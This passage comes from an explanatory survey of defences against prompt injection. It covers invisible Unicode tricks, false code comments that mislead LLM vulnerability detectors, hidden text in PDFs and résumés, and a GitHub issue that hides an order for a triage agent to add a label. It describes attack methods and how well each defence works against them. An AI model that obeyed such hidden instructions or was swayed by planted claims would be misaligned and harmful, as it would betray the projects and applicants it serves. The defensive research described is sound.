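Templates complicate this rule, because an outsider's new issue or pull request also contains the project's template text. The software can keep a comment that matches the template exactly, but looser matching would be risky. The researchers' check accepted a comment that contained the template's text and was up to twice as long as the template. That was reasonable for counting, but in a filter it would let an attacker add an instruction to the end of a template comment.

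Cisco published a short Python function that deletes all tag characters, which are invisible, and warned that it could remove legitimate flag emoji. Cisco also offers a detection rule that raises an alarm when text contains more than ten tag characters. The flag of England contains six, so two of these flags cause a false alarm. To avoid these errors, a filter could keep the exact sequences for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales and delete all other tag characters.

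Zero-width characters have too many legitimate uses for a short list, because Persian uses the non-joiner in many ordinary words. Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 passages of invisible Unicode in the popular READMEs and found that almost all were legitimate. Only one contained an instruction for visitors' agents, which was to praise a contributor's work. Deleting all of these characters would have damaged far more text than it protected.

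### Comments in code under review

Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected deleting all comments before a security review because earlier research had found that comments help models detect flaws. Results from Sun and colleagues and from Thornton leave it unclear whether comments do help.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested four other defences against their attacking model, which writes false comments and revises them. The table shows the share of flaws that a detector found in the code without these comments but missed because one was added.

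| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Tell the model not to trust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Also tell it to judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Review the bare code separately, then show the comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Delete comments that the visible code cannot confirm | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

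Telling the model not to trust comments made little difference to three of the four detectors. OpenVul and VulTrial often described a comment as untrusted but later repeated its claim as fact.

A separate review of the code without its comments produces a first verdict that the comments can't influence, but the detector can change that verdict after reading them. In VulTrial, several instances of GPT-4o debate each suspected flaw, and the debate usually led them to abandon the correct verdict.

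A stricter system would not allow this. Let V(e) be the flaws found in the bare code and V(e, h) those found in the code with comments. If the system reports

V(e) ∪ V(e, h),

which is every flaw in either list, nothing in h can remove a flaw that the first review found. Thornton's double review works this way, at the cost of a second run of the model.

Deleting only unconfirmed comments kept the rate below 3% for all four detectors, and only VulnLLM-R did better with another defence. But Wu and Nita-Rotaru gave this defence an easier test. They let the attacking model revise its comments for up to five rounds against each of the other defences, but for this one they reused comments from earlier attacks, which the model had not adapted to get past the deletion step. A language model decides what to delete, so an attacker who can observe the results might learn to mislead that model as well.

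The rates also don't measure how many useful comments this defence would delete. An honest programmer may write in a comment that every caller checks a name's length, and a model that sees only one file cannot confirm this. Such comments often contain information missing from the code under review.

### Comparing the text with the page

Software can also search for hidden text. Murray's PhantomLint does this by comparing the text extracted from a PDF or web page with what a person could read on the rendered page.

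1. The tool splits the document into small blocks of text.
2. A small language model compares short stretches of each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as a request for a positive review. It marks stretches with a similar meaning.
3. For each block with a marked stretch, the tool finds the area of the page that the block occupies and renders it as an image.
4. Tesseract reads the words in the image. The tool first blurs areas with little contrast, because Tesseract can read nearly white letters that people cannot see.
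5. The tool lists the words that are in the extracted text but not in the image. If they overlap with a marked stretch, it reports a hidden prompt.

The area has to be small because the same phrase may be visible elsewhere on the page. Murray's paper, for example, quotes many hidden prompts in visible text.

The comparison does not depend on how the author hid the text. PhantomLint detected text in a font that draws every letter as a blank, which a rule that looks for white letters would miss. The tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 test documents that Murray made, which covered nine hiding methods. It also found at least part of the prompt in all 113 real documents with hidden prompts, and did not flag six with visible prompts.

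Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for common phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list. The perfect score on these documents therefore shows that the comparison works on real files, but not how often the tool would miss a prompt with unusual wording.

To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It flagged three (0.09%), all false alarms. In two, Tesseract had misread letters from other alphabets, and the third contained a block of very small print.

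The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in papers they originally accepted, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. Murray describes checking the three alarms but not the other papers.

The tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, so checking the whole conference would take about 62 hours. That is acceptable for a conference that checks its papers once, but 68 seconds is too long for an assistant that has to summarise a page while the user waits.

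PhantomLint saves time by rendering only the blocks with suspicious phrases, but it misses hidden statements that don't resemble a prompt. The hidden £5 price on the bakery's page is not similar to any of the ten phrases, so the tool would not check whether a visitor can see it. Checking every block would reveal the price but take longer, and every misread word could cause a false alarm.

An alarm does not by itself stop hidden text from affecting the model's output. Someone still has to remove the text, and deleting only the highlighted words may leave some of it behind. A system could instead give the model only the words that Tesseract reads on the page. Hidden text would then affect the model only if Tesseract could read it, but the model would receive reading errors and lose the accessibility labels.

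### Marking text as data

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines stripping with a "fence", a pair of markers around the applicant's text. The model's standing instructions describe everything between the markers as untrusted data that it must not obey. ResumeShield prepares each résumé in four stages.

1. It keeps only the text that a browser would display.
2. It deletes invisible formatting characters and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones.
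3. It replaces phrases that match known instructions with a note that it has removed something.
4. It puts the remaining text inside the fence, after deleting any copies of the markers that the applicant included to close the fence early.

A separate detector looks for signs of hidden text and can send a résumé to a person for review.

Barach tested the system on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an injection, either as plain visible text or in one of eight hidden or disguised forms. Half the injections used well-known wording, and Barach wrote the other half to get past ResumeShield's own filter. Barach counted an attack as successful if the screening program followed the injected instructions, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the applicant moved into the top group.

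Barach then switched off parts of the defence to find out what each one contributed.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Stage 3 only (remove known instructions) | 61.1% |
| Stage 1 only (keep displayed text) | 33.3% |
| Stages 1 to 3, without the fence | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| All four stages | 0% |

The 16.7% is 12 of the 72 attacks. Each of the nine delivery methods had four reworded attacks, and three of the methods used letters that a person could see: ordinary text, text with lookalike letters, and text with invisible characters between the letters. That makes 12 reworded attacks in visible text, so these were apparently the ones that got past the filters after stripping removed the hidden ones.

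The 0% for the fence is much weaker evidence because the screening program was not a language model. Barach wrote it to obey instructions outside the fence and never those inside, so the fence was certain to work. Barach acknowledges this and expects the fence to work only some of the time with a real language model.

Barach still concludes that separating the text works better than filtering it, but that depends on the real model. Suppose it obeys a share a of the injections without any defence and a share b when they are inside a fence. If the filters stop five-sixths of the attacks, as they did in this test, a/6 will remain. The fence is better than the filters only if

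b < a/6,

so it must prevent more than five-sixths of the obedience.

Warnings have sometimes worked well. In tests by Aiersilan and colleagues, telling the models that the pasted text was only data nearly always stopped them from obeying it. But a similar warning made almost no difference to three of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors. Warnings may therefore work better than filters for some models and attacks and worse for others.

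*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) shows that the software that runs a model can stop all information from flowing out of a marked passage, so replacing the passage with another of the same length in the same position changes nothing outside it.

Barach wrote the attacks, the filters and the screening program, so the benchmark cannot show how well ResumeShield would work in practice. It includes attacks designed to defeat ResumeShield's own filter, which makes the test of the filtering stages fairer but not the test of the fence. A better test would use real models and have someone else revise the attacks against the complete system. ResumeShield is open source and can work with a real model, so other researchers could run that test.

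The benchmark is more useful for checking changes to ResumeShield. ResumeShield's developers run the benchmark automatically and reject any change if the system then prevents fewer than 95% of the attacks.

The defence takes less than half a millisecond per résumé and adds only about 55 tokens, though the test résumés were short, averaging 462 characters. It does not yet handle PDF or Word files, which many applicants submit.

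The defence may also harm applicants. The detector raised no false alarms on 32 clean résumés, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Stage 2 could also misspell a Persian name by deleting a zero-width character, or a Russian name by replacing some of its letters. Barach recommends sending suspicious résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

### Keeping rules beside the model

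A false explanation in a file can still persuade a model that ignores the file's instructions. The fake security product described earlier worked this way, and a warning about false claims only roughly halved the benign verdicts. Choi and colleagues therefore propose that ordinary software check the claims before the model reads them.

For example, the software that summarises a Windows program can verify the program's digital signature and give the model the result in a field separate from the file's text.

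| Claim in the file | What the software finds | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a known security company | A valid signature from that company | Verified |
| Made by a known security company | No signature | Unverified |
| Made by a known security company | A valid signature from a different company | Contradicted |

The software could also compare the file's name, size and version number with the company's real products. For Linux programs, it could check which package the file came from.

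An attacker can write any story in the file but cannot produce the company's signature without its secret key. If the system accepts the claim only when the signature is valid, the story makes no difference. But if the model makes the final decision after reading both the facts and the story, the story can still influence it. Choi and colleagues did not test how much the separate field would help.

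The checks need maintenance, because companies change their products and certificates. They also put small developers at a disadvantage, since many harmless programs have no signature. An unverified claim should therefore be ignored, not treated as a sign that the file is malicious.

For source code, a static analyser can provide the facts, as it did in one of Thornton's defences.

Rules can also limit the damage from a wrong answer. Nakibly and Babo recommend giving an agent that labels issues permission to read issues and add labels, but no secret keys and no ability to change code. They also advise projects not to let a model's verdict alone open a security gate. A project can require an approval that only a maintainer can give. GitHub similarly restricts the Copilot cloud agent's internet access to keep the agent from sending secrets to an attacker's server.

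None of these limits makes the model's output independent of h. They reduce what an attacker gains by changing the output.

A filter should also accept a file only after an explicit clean verdict, and treat an empty reply, an error or a refusal as no verdict.

1. Strip the excluded text and ask the model again.
2. If there is still no verdict, run rule-based checks, such as signatures and a search for suspicious installation scripts.
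3. If these don't settle the matter, hold the file for a person.

Under the safety condition, the second attempt loses nothing important when the goal is to protect a computer from malware. Stripping the comments would remove a weapons passage like the one in the Shai-Hulud files. In the GitHub replay, Claude Opus 5.5 also left far fewer items unanswered once the comments were removed.

Stripping would not help if the attacker put the passage in an unused string, or if the malware itself caused the refusal. Those files would go on to the rule-based checks. Signatures miss new malware, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a file is safe, and the filter should still hold a file that the model refuses to assess and the rules don't flag.

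Examining held files takes time. If a package registry received 10,000 files a day and 1% of them ended without a verdict, its staff would have to examine 100 a day. An attacker could lengthen the queue by submitting many files that cause refusals. The registry could limit how many files a new account may submit, but honest developers would sometimes have to wait.

### What happens to the false issue

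The issue about `greet` contains a hidden order and a false visible claim, and the defences affect them differently.

| Defence | Hidden order to add the "ready" label | Visible claim that `load` limits names |
|---|---|---|
| Strip HTML comments | Removed | Reaches both agents |
| Compare the raw text with the displayed page | Found, if the tool examines HTML comments | Not found, because it is in both views |
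| Put the issue inside a fence | Reaches the triage agent, which may be less likely to obey | Reaches both agents as data |
| Let only maintainers add the label | Cannot start the coding agent | May persuade a maintainer |
| Check the claim against the code | No effect | Contradicted, if the analyser can follow the names from `load` to `greet` |
| Hold the issue if an agent gives no answer | Helps only if the order causes a refusal | Helps only if the claim causes a refusal |

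PhantomLint would probably miss the order. Murray describes it as examining the text nodes of a web page, and an HTML comment is a different kind of node. None of PhantomLint's ten phrases is about labels either. A simpler tool that lists every HTML comment would find the order.

Stripping removes the order, so the maintainer and both agents read the same issue, but its claim about `load` is still false. A fence does not solve this either, because the triage agent is supposed to consider what the reporter describes. Barach excludes visible false claims from ResumeShield's scope for the same reason and treats them as a fact-checking problem.

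Barach also argues that if attackers hide an instruction, a detector can find signs of the hiding, and if they leave it visible, a person may notice it. This argument holds for the order to the triage agent, which would look strange in an ordinary bug report, but not for the claim about `load`, which the stranger has no reason to hide because it looks like something any user might write.

The project therefore has to check the claim itself. Before removing the length check from `greet`, the coding agent could test whether `load` accepts a 16-character name.
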